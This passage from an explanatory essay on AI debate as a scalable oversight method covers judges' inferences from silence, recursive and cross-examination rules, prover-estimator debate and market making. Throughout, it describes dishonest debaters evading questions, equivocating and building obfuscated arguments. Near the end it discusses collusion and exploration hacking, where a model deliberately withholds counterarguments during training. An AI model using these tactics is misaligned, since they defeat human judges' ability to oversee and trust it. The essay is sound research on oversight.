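Researchers could start with the debates that Michael and colleagues published, in which judges stated a probability after every round. They could look for claims that an opponent had a chance to answer but didn't, and check whether judges became more confident in those claims. The results would only be suggestive, because opponents are most likely to leave the most convincing claims unanswered.

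A proper test would change what silence means without changing what the debaters say, much as Kneeland changed only a distant player's payoffs in the ring games. In the lease debate, every judge could read the first two statements, Alice's claim about clause 14 and Bob's reply about notice, and then state the probability that nothing overrides clause 14.

The judges would differ only in what they know about the debaters. One group would learn that Bob had read the whole lease and would be paid only if he won. A second would learn that he had seen only clause 14 and that Alice did not know this. A third would learn that he had read the whole lease, but that Alice knew from studying his earlier debates which kinds of clause he tends to overlook.

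Suppose the experimenter also tells judges that such claims are true half the time, and that Bob, when he has read the lease, attacks 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones. If Alice knows his weaknesses, he attacks only 30% of her false claims. The judges' answers should then look like this:

| What the judge knows | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob read the whole lease | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
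| Bob read only clause 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice knows what Bob overlooks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Only judges at step 2 or above should give different answers in the first two rows, and only judges at step 3 should give different answers in the first and last rows. Verdicts alone wouldn't show these differences reliably, so the judges have to state probabilities.

In real debates nobody will give the judge Bob's rates, so another version should leave them out and ask judges to estimate them. A judge who thinks Bob catches 30% of false claims and answers 0.53 has reasoned correctly from a low opinion of Bob, and needs better information about the debaters. A judge who thinks he catches 90% and still answers 0.5 hasn't used that belief, and needs help with the inference.

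The experiment should also test separately whether judges can make the inference themselves and whether they can follow it when it is stated. In some debates, Alice could add that Bob would have quoted an overriding clause if there were one. This argument is good if Bob has read the whole lease but bad if he has seen only clause 14. Judges who understand it should accept it only in the first case, while those who are merely impressed by it will accept it in both.

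Such an experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 44% of judges reason at step 2 and the rest ignore Bob's silence, the average answers in the first two rows should differ by about 0.17. If only 19% reason at step 2, the difference should be about 0.07. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the experimenter would need about 35 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, and about 180 for the smaller one.

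To find out which step a particular person reaches, the experimenter would have to give that person several debates of each kind, with different leases. The first few should come without feedback. The experimenter could then start telling the person after each debate whether the claim was true, to see how much practice can reduce any shortfall.

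## Rules that narrow the debate to one small disagreement

Practice may teach judges to reason further, but developers can also write rules that leave judges less to work out. For example, the rules can require debaters to narrow their disagreement to a single claim that the judge can check. The debaters search through the arguments, and the judge decides only that claim.

### One path through the tree

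The full case for an answer is usually a tree. The answer rests on a few claims, each of those rests on a few more, and so on. If every claim rests on three others and the tree has five layers below the answer, the bottom layer has 243 claims. In a debate, Alice builds the tree and Bob picks one claim to dispute at each layer, so after five choices the judge has only one claim to check.

Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong. Bob wants to win, so he will choose a path that leads to a mistake if there is one. If he ends up at a true claim, Alice's tree probably has no mistakes. The judge makes a similar inference when interpreting Bob's silence, but here the inference covers all 242 bottom-level claims he passed over.

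Debaters can halve a long calculation in the same way as the list of 1,024 numbers, with Alice stating the result at each midpoint. Twenty choices are enough to narrow a disagreement about a million-step calculation to a single step.

The judge can sometimes decide a debate without understanding the final claim. Irving and colleagues imagine a long proof in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in line 4. Lines 1 to 3 state, roughly, that X is the partner of Y, that there is only one Y, and that nothing has more than one partner. Line 4 states the conclusion that there is only one X. The judge can see that this follows without knowing what X and Y are, so Alice loses. She can't attack line 2 instead, because she has already said the first mistake comes later.

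### What each round adds

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, shows what narrowing could achieve with ideal players. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

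| Statements | When Alice should win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge can see unaided that the answer is yes | P |
| 1 | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| 2 | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Alice has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a convincing answer | Σ₃P |
| Fixed number n | The same pattern continues for n statements | ΣₙP |
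| Grows polynomially with the question | The pattern continues for as long as the question needs | PSPACE |

NP covers questions whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as whether a huge sudoku can be completed. With a single expert's answer and no opponent, a judge can settle questions only up to this level. The vacation question needs the next level, because the best destination has to beat every alternative that Bob could name. PSPACE covers every question a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and exact counts of enormous collections.

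A fixed cap on rounds keeps debate at one level of this table. Complexity theorists generally expect each level to contain questions that the level below can't handle, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a cap puts some questions out of reach however clever the debaters are. In the earlier debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers, capping the splits at three would leave a dispute about 128 numbers, which the judge can't add.

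If Alice split the list into four parts each time instead of two, she would get from 1,024 numbers to a single number in five splits instead of ten. The debate would be less deep, but the judge would have to read more in each round to check that the four subtotals add up.

Debaters could also argue that a question is too deep for the cap. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice says that a game will go on too long to settle in 100 moves. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the cap was long enough. Otherwise the judge should accept that the question is still open. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice if Alice gives a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

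All these levels concern argument depth. Alice has to plan for Bob's replies and her answers to them, but a judge who can check the last claim doesn't have to think about what either debater expected.

### Physics debates that would not narrow

In the 2019 OpenAI experiments, Barnes and colleagues found that real debates often don't narrow by themselves. They used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

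At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The team worried that these workers were rushing, so it switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

One problem was that the dishonest debater could evade the honest debater's questions about weak parts of the argument by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater asked what that meant, then asked a different question. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

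The dishonest debater could also break the problem down misleadingly. Each later claim might then be true, but together they would lead to the wrong answer.

Reading more carefully might not have helped. Beth Barnes, who worked on the experiments, said on Daniel Filan's AI alignment podcast that if two physicists each claim the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can't tell which claim to look into. But the debaters know which mistake is real, so the team looked for rules that would make use of that knowledge.

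### Counting primes under the OpenAI rules

The rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on use recursion, which means that each new round concerns one disputed claim from the round before:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument of two to four smaller claims. The whole argument can have at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
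3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The rounds continue until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches its depth limit.
6. The judge decides who won the last round, reading earlier rounds only for context. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

One example is a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. Bob correctly says eight, and Alice says nine. Suppose Alice counts five up to 10 and four between 11 and 20. The second number is right, so Bob objects only to the first and says there are four primes up to 10. Alice challenges this claim, which becomes the subject of the next round.

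Alice now says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. Bob objects that there is only one between 5 and 10, and Alice challenges him again. The judge looks at the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and decides for Bob without checking any number above 10.

The judge needs no strategic reasoning to reach this verdict. But anyone who concludes from it that there are eight primes up to 20 assumes that Alice would not have let the debate depend on a false claim if her answer had been right. The judge doesn't need this inference, because under the rules the last round alone decides the debate.

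The assumption can fail if an honest debater makes a mistake. If Bob accidentally lists 9 as a prime and Alice objects, he should concede, because challenging her could lose him the whole debate even though his answer is right. If the debate ends because nobody challenges anything, the judge has to interpret the concessions, and the team had only the rough instruction described earlier for doing that.

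Someone also has to choose which challenged objection to pursue. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test as hard as possible. An honest debater who challenges only mistaken objections should win whichever one is chosen.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes described another rule, which lets a debater give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice takes away 5. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, he can give up 20 points for four choices, expose it and still gain 80. If Alice is lying and Bob has made no mistakes, she can keep giving up points without ever finding a mistake. If debaters lost no points by choosing, she could steer every debate towards some pointless question and force a draw.

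Under this rule, the judge doesn't have to guess where to look, but still has to trust that whoever paid knew where the mistake was and that the undisputed claims are true. Barnes said that a transcript is convincing only to someone who assumes that the unchallenged answers were correct.

### Words with two meanings

Recursion also made it harder for judges to keep track of the surrounding argument when a debate moved to one small claim. The claim's meaning may depend on that argument.

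In an example Barnes and colleagues give from the iceberg debates, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't show that the water spills over. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

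The judge can't simply punish vague statements, because the 250-character limit forces honest debaters to be vague too. A judge could notice the trick by asking why a debater chose such a convenient word, but that is like asking whether Alice worded her lease argument loosely on purpose, which took step 3.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution is cross-examination. AI debaters are programs, so developers can save a copy of Alice from the moment she wrote a statement. Bob can later ask that copy what the statement meant and show the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about the later debate, so it can't tell which meaning would help Alice now.

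In the prime debate, Bob can ask a copy of Alice what "between 5 and 10" means. If the range excludes 5, her claim that it contains two primes is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but she has counted 5 twice, so Bob can attack her addition instead. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he should be able to predict her answer and choose the right objection.

Alice could try to escape by answering at random, but the rules let Bob ask copies of her the same question several times. If he asks ten copies and each picks one of two meanings with equal probability, the chance that all ten agree is only about 0.2%. Bob can show the judge two answers that contradict each other, and the judge doesn't need to know why Alice was vague.

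An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that making a dishonest debater commit to one answer can help the honest debater win. Two AI debaters took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge, which recognised the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. One debater was honest and the other tried to make the judge see a different digit. The honest debater won 74.4% of games when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit in advance.

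In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose supporting evidence is exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues found the technique promising in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate. They also warn that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. This might make training unstable, because the opponent is also a copy.

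Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers proposed substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, Alice has a teammate who leaves the room. The teammate later reads the debate up to the disputed statement and says what it meant. If Bob's teammate can tell Alice's answer from her teammate's, Bob's side wins.

In cross-examination, debaters may choose which answer to show, so the judge must also infer whether that answer was typical. If an honest debater gives a careless answer one time in ten, an opponent who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one careless answer. Requiring debaters to show every answer would avoid this problem but give the judge more to read.

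### How few bits a judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge could read and still get the right answer. They define Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits (0s or 1s) of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to decide every case correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. The transcript can be much longer than that.

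Their main method resembles the prime debate but needs only one challenge. They describe a calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads the name, the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes log₂(s) + 3 bits in total.

If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge must also read at least log₂(n) bits. After reading a bit, the judge can look in one of two places, depending on whether it was 0 or 1. With k reads, there are therefore fewer than 2^k places where the judge could look. If the number of places is less than n, some question bit can never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose at random where to look, and make occasional mistakes, lowers this minimum by at most about three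 reads.

Their main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the length of the question. So reading very little doesn't reduce what debate can do in theory.

For a question of one million bits, the minimum is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 reads are enough however complex the problem is, but their own upper limit grows with the calculation:

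| Gates in the calculation | Bits that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |

Even 43 bits is only about as much information as nine random letters. Real judges read far more than that in a single statement.

These numbers count the bits a judge inspects, not steps of strategic reasoning. If the gate Bob named is correct, the judge sides with Alice, on the assumption that Bob would have named a faulty gate if there were one. With a billion gates, the judge trusts Alice about almost all of them because Bob challenged only one. This inference is built into the rule, so the judge doesn't have to make it, but it is sound only if Bob could have found the fault.

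Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that he could, because their debaters have unlimited computing power. They also assume that everybody knows exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, which isn't true of a human judge. They list both assumptions as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models need so few reads.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

The OpenAI team found that real debaters can't always locate a mistake. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. They squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say where the mistake was.

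An honest debater in this position has to guess which claim to dispute. Suppose Alice's argument rests on about a million basic claims, eight of them false, and Bob narrows them to one by choosing a half at random 20 times. His chance of ending at a false claim is about 1 in 131,000. When he ends at a true one, as he almost certainly will, a judge who trusts him to know where the mistake was will side with Alice.

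*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this for some questions. Like an earlier design called prover-estimator debate, its protocol covers only arguments that survive a few small errors. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for the next round. A person judges only the last claim.

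Suppose the judge should accept a claim if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, one error would be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

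Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 when two thirds of the papers supposedly support the claim. If every round has a sensitivity of at most ρ and there are d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1 in ρ^d. Repeating the debate raises the chance. This table uses ρ = 4 and 99 smaller claims per round:

| Rounds | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the tree |
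|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 766 | about 96 million |

This takes far less human time than checking every claim, but each extra round roughly quadruples the time it takes. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better if it can only ask people for judgments and can't examine how they make them. Limiting the depth of debates therefore saves human time and makes them easier to follow.

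Their protocol requires less trust in Bob than the OpenAI rules do. He has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which claim is false. The judge still has to trust that Bob picked at random, though software could make the choice for him. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, so in the terms of Kneeland's ring game a debater needs only order 1 to choose it.

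However, this doesn't help with a proof whose 99 steps all have to be right. One false step invalidates it, so its sensitivity is 99. Bob could reject it as too sensitive under any reasonable limit, even if every step were true.

### When the judge chooses what to check

A judge who can check something isn't always better off. In an experiment with Llama language models, two copies of a larger model debated questions about fictional countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge had not read the descriptions of these countries, but could ask a helper model whether the text supported a particular statement. This table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with 318 debates behind each figure:

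| Questions the judge could ask | Larger model as judge | Smaller model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm seems to come from asking only a few questions.

The two judges tended to make different mistakes. In about 60% of the debates that the larger judge got wrong because of checking, it had asked the helper about a roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the helper had said no. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention any dispute, so the helper should have said that the text didn't address the question. A better helper would avoid some of these mistakes.

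The smaller judge's mistakes are more relevant to debate rules. In about 80% of the debates it got wrong because of checking, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then sided with that debater. In the prime debate, the number of primes between 5 and 10 settled the debate because the debaters had already narrowed their disagreement to it. The smaller judge, however, had to choose what to check while the whole case was still in dispute.

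These are weak models by current standards, and people might choose better questions. A useful follow-up would let each debater pick which of its opponent's statements the judge checks. If the judges then stopped doing worse, their poor choice of questions was probably the cause.

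## Rules that replace the judge's inference

Rules that narrow a debate to one claim work only if the honest debater can find the false part of a false argument. Alice can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims instead of looking for the flaw. Market making replaces the two opposing debaters with a model trained to predict what the judge will end up believing.

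### When silence stops being evidence

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a recipe for these obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. Alice doesn't need to know which. She can split both claims again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. In a real debate, she would choose claims that sound like an honest debater's.

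Suppose that Alice's answer is right half the time. If it is right, all 1,024 claims are true, and if it is wrong, one of them is false. Bob disputes one claim, and the judge checks it and finds that it is true. How sure the judge should now be of Alice's answer depends on how good Bob is at finding flaws:

| Chance that Bob finds the false claim if there is one | Belief in Alice's answer |
|---|---|
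| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,024 (he picks at random) | 50.02% |

If Bob can only pick at random, the judge would have to check about 910 of the claims to be 90% sure.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for Bob's silence. If he can't tell true claims from false ones, he attacks both equally often, so the judge learns nothing from his silence. Yet each claim looks safe by itself, because it has a 99.95% chance of being true.

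Deeper strategic reasoning doesn't help the judge here. The judge needs to know whether Bob would have found a flaw, and the transcript doesn't show this. Bob can say there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to factor RSA-2048, and nobody is known to be able to do that. The dishonest debater can then reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake.

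Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof would be easy to find and that factors are hard to find. They were more worried about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and the honest arguments were long and fragile too. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single small claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

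### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare Bob's problem to reviewing someone else's code. A reviewer often can't point to the bug but can tell that a program is likely to have one. Their protocol lets Bob win by saying so. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each of her claims is to be true. A revised version from July 2026 works like this:

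1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Software draws a yes or a no using Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely each combination of them is. Software draws a combination and works out whether the larger claim would then be true.
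5. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite. Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues with that one.
7. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the software's draw.

The stakes rise in each round by a factor ρ, the same measure of sensitivity as in Li and colleagues' protocol. The example below uses ρ = 4 and splits the claim only once. The true answer is yes, Alice says so, and she always picks the claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Bob can be honest, or he can start by giving her answer only a 20% chance:

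| What Bob does | First draw | Check against smaller claims | Person's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20%, then gives honest probabilities | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Says 20%, then lowers the smaller claims to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, the smaller claims imply that the answer is yes, which contradicts Bob's 20%. In the third row, he avoids the contradiction, but only by being at least 20 points too low on one of the smaller claims. Alice picks that claim, and the person finds that it is true. With either lie, Bob loses 0.15 more than he would by being honest.

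Now suppose the true answer is no, but Alice says yes and gives ten claims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob assigns her answer a probability of zero and each claim 90%, and he adds that exactly one claim is false. His numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the check. If she picks a claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero, compared with the 0.0625 she would have earned by answering honestly.

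Under these rules, the judge doesn't have to interpret a debater's silence. Bob must give a numerical estimate for every claim, and the judge decides only whether one claim is true. Some inference from what a debater leaves unchallenged is still needed, because Alice picks one claim and nobody examines the others. If she gains little from her pick, Bob's other estimates were presumably no worse. This inference is built into the scoring, so the judge doesn't have to make it, but the developer has to trust that Alice would have picked Bob's worst mistake.

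### What the theorem promises

The theorem shows that if Alice knows the answers to all the claims she uses, and her argument is stable, she can be honest and earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. It also limits what she can earn by lying. For any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Against that Bob, an Alice who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of what a consistently honest Alice can.

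Stability here means that if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a ρε chance of changing. The original proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and repaired it by using each claim's overall probability.

A lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make lying a winning strategy. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true answer, Bob can beat it, so some correct answers lose. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version, wrote that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors add up, such as a long proof. She thought the result shouldn't do much to change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought it plausible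 that they are rarer than she had feared, and that honest debaters in her own experiments could have found sturdier arguments from independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

Bob's computing power is another limit. He may use more than Alice, and the theorem's upper limit on how much includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per split. This factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at a time. That takes more rounds, which shrink the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096 per debate, while the last round alone can raise or lower her reward by almost 1. Training would need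 very many debates to detect such a small difference.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of the blog post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol is meant for two copies of the same model, or two similar models, and wouldn't work if Alice were the stronger model.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages. A stronger AI model judged the last claim. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones, and Bob's estimates stayed near 50% although he could read the passage.

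Guan and Hou argue that the theorem's incentives don't produce anything the models can learn, though they say their results don't refute the theorem. The models may have been too weak to split a claim sensibly. The experiment also changed the rules by training Bob to match the correct answers rather than to minimise Alice's reward, and it included no obfuscated arguments. So it is still unknown whether capable models would learn to play this game well.

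### Predicting what the judge will believe

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed a different way to spare the judge from having to make this inference. One model, the predictor, estimates what the judge will believe after hearing all the arguments. Another, the adversary, looks for the argument that would change this estimate most.

In the lease example, the predictor first estimates a 90% chance that the judge will conclude that the tenant may leave early. The adversary quotes clause 22, which seems to forbid this, and the estimate falls to 15%. The adversary then points out that clause 22 covers only shops, and the estimate rises to 85%. The adversary earns a larger reward for a larger change. When the estimates stop changing, the judge reads the arguments and gives an opinion. The predictor's score depends on how close each estimate was to that opinion.

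After enough training, the predictor should anticipate both arguments about clause 22 and give an initial estimate of about 85%. The adversary can no longer change that estimate by quoting the clause. Developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary, so users can read the estimate without reading any arguments. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker, who sets a price, and the adversary to a trader who profits by producing news. The price is stable if no news the trader could produce would change it.

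People still have to read arguments during training, but they don't have to compare two opponents' motives, because a single adversary argues for whichever side would move the estimate. The rule still relies on an inference from silence, which is that a stable estimate means the adversary has no good arguments left. The estimate would also stay stable if the adversary were weak or holding back.

In market making, the predictor learns what the judge will believe, which may be false. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 42% of the judges ended up with the wrong answer, and a perfect predictor would have predicted their mistakes. The method doesn't make judges reason more deeply either. If judges take statements at face value, the predictor will learn to expect that. Market making works only if the adversary finds, for each mistake, an argument that convinces the judge to correct it. Hubinger accepts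 that judges might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that cross-examining earlier copies of the adversary would help.

A reader objected that market making might also require the judge to read far more than debate does. A judge adding up 1,024 numbers two at a time would need 1,023 additions. Debaters can avoid this by splitting the list and disputing one half, but in market making the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals.

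Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own estimates for the two halves. The judge would then only have to add them, assuming that the adversary would already have exploited any mistake. This resembles trusting a claim because no one contested it, and it has the same weakness, since the predictor's estimates will often be wrong early in training. The same reader pointed out that two wrong estimates could support each other. For example, 2 + 5 = 8 could be justified by 8 − 5 = 2, which could in turn be justified by 2 + 5 = 8. With long sums, the judge might not notice the error.

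The adversary must also choose each move only for the reward that move earns. An adversary that planned ahead could mislead the judge, then correct the mistake, and earn a reward each time. Hubinger thinks developers could detect this planning more easily than a debater's plans across many debates, but nobody has shown how to detect it reliably.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with language models. The same model played both roles, with no training and no human judge, and produced at most ten estimates. On five sets of questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models, while the change for GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Models can evidently improve some answers by arguing with themselves. But Gho and colleagues assumed both sides argued in good faith,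 so they didn't test whether a deceptive adversary could mislead the judge.

### Telling judges what silence is worth

A much simpler aid is to tell judges how often Bob lets false claims pass. This may not help much. In the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, receivers didn't improve after seeing general statistics, but they did improve when they learned the true number after every round.

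How developers present the statistics might matter, though. Those receivers still had to work out for themselves what silence meant, and so would a judge who is told only that Bob attacks 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones. The developer could instead do the calculation and put a note beside each uncontested claim, such as "In practice debates, 89% of the claims that Bob left alone were true." The judge could then use the number without reasoning about Bob. Nobody seems to have tested such notes in debates.

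The developer would have to keep the notes up to date. If Bob gets worse at catching Alice's lies and attacks only 30% of them, the note would still show 89% when the correct figure is 53%. To measure the share to within five percentage points, the developer would need about 150 uncontested claims already known to be true or false, and a new set whenever the debaters changed much. Claims that Bob had no time to answer would need a separate figure.

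Obfuscated arguments would make even an accurate note misleading. In the example with 1,024 claims, judges would read that 99.95% of uncontested claims are true, although half of Alice's answers are wrong. A developer should also tell judges how often whole answers were right when nobody found a flaw.

Practice with feedback lets judges learn from their mistakes without understanding the formula. But it can teach them only about flaws that somebody can identify afterwards, so they may learn to trust long arguments that merely went unrefuted. Another option is to choose better judges. Barnes and Christiano accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the physics problems in the debates would still be hard for them. Such a test excludes careless judges, but it doesn't measure how well judges interpret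 a debater's silence.

Researchers could test these aids now, at little expense, with people and existing models. Barnes has argued for experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and for asking whether they reach the right answer very reliably instead of whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin. Such an experiment could include both notes and practice.

### What the human still has to get right

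All of these methods end with human judgment, or with a model that imitates it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research at the company won't sabotage its work. The argument relies on debate training, and one of its main assumptions is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

In its online version of the sketch, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) describes debate as a shortcut that avoids having judges decide every path through the full tree of arguments. Even a perfect shortcut would reproduce the judges' errors. Random errors should average out over training, so the developer has to show that systematic errors are small. A low average error rate isn't enough, because debaters would learn to steer debates to the claims that judges most often get wrong, much as Bob would learn to choose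 subtle omissions.

Judges who stop reasoning at the same step misread the same silences, so a shared limit on strategic depth is a systematic error. Prover-estimator debate protects against this error because the judge has no silence to read, but it doesn't protect against other systematic errors. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the blog post, imagined judges who always think unpleasant-sounding claims are unlikely. Alice could exploit this bias because she writes the claims and picks the one that a person will judge. Bob could predict the bias and adjust his estimates, but the adjusted estimates might contradict each other, and Alice could exploit that instead. Irving agreed that biased judges are a big issue. One idea in the sketch is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

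A judge who reads less can also miss mistakes. A judge who sees only the last claim can't notice that Alice changed the meaning of a word earlier in the debate. UK AISI points out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't catch such inconsistencies.

A developer could check judges' verdicts against known answers in mathematics. But good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers, and it is unclear how small the errors would have to be. If a model imitates the judges, the developer must also show that the model doesn't misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

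The sketch also requires that debaters not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. If Bob did this, he would stay silent about some false claims however well the judge reasoned about his incentives, so anyone would learn less from his silence. UK AISI lists several ways to look for exploration hacking, including training Bob further while Alice stays fixed to see whether her reward falls, but says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

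The table uses the ladder of judging to compare what each method leaves for the judge to infer. "None" means the judge doesn't have to reason about the debaters. Every method also assumes that the judges' remaining errors aren't systematic and that the models aren't holding back.

| Method | Strategic depth the judge needs | Assumption that replaces the rest |
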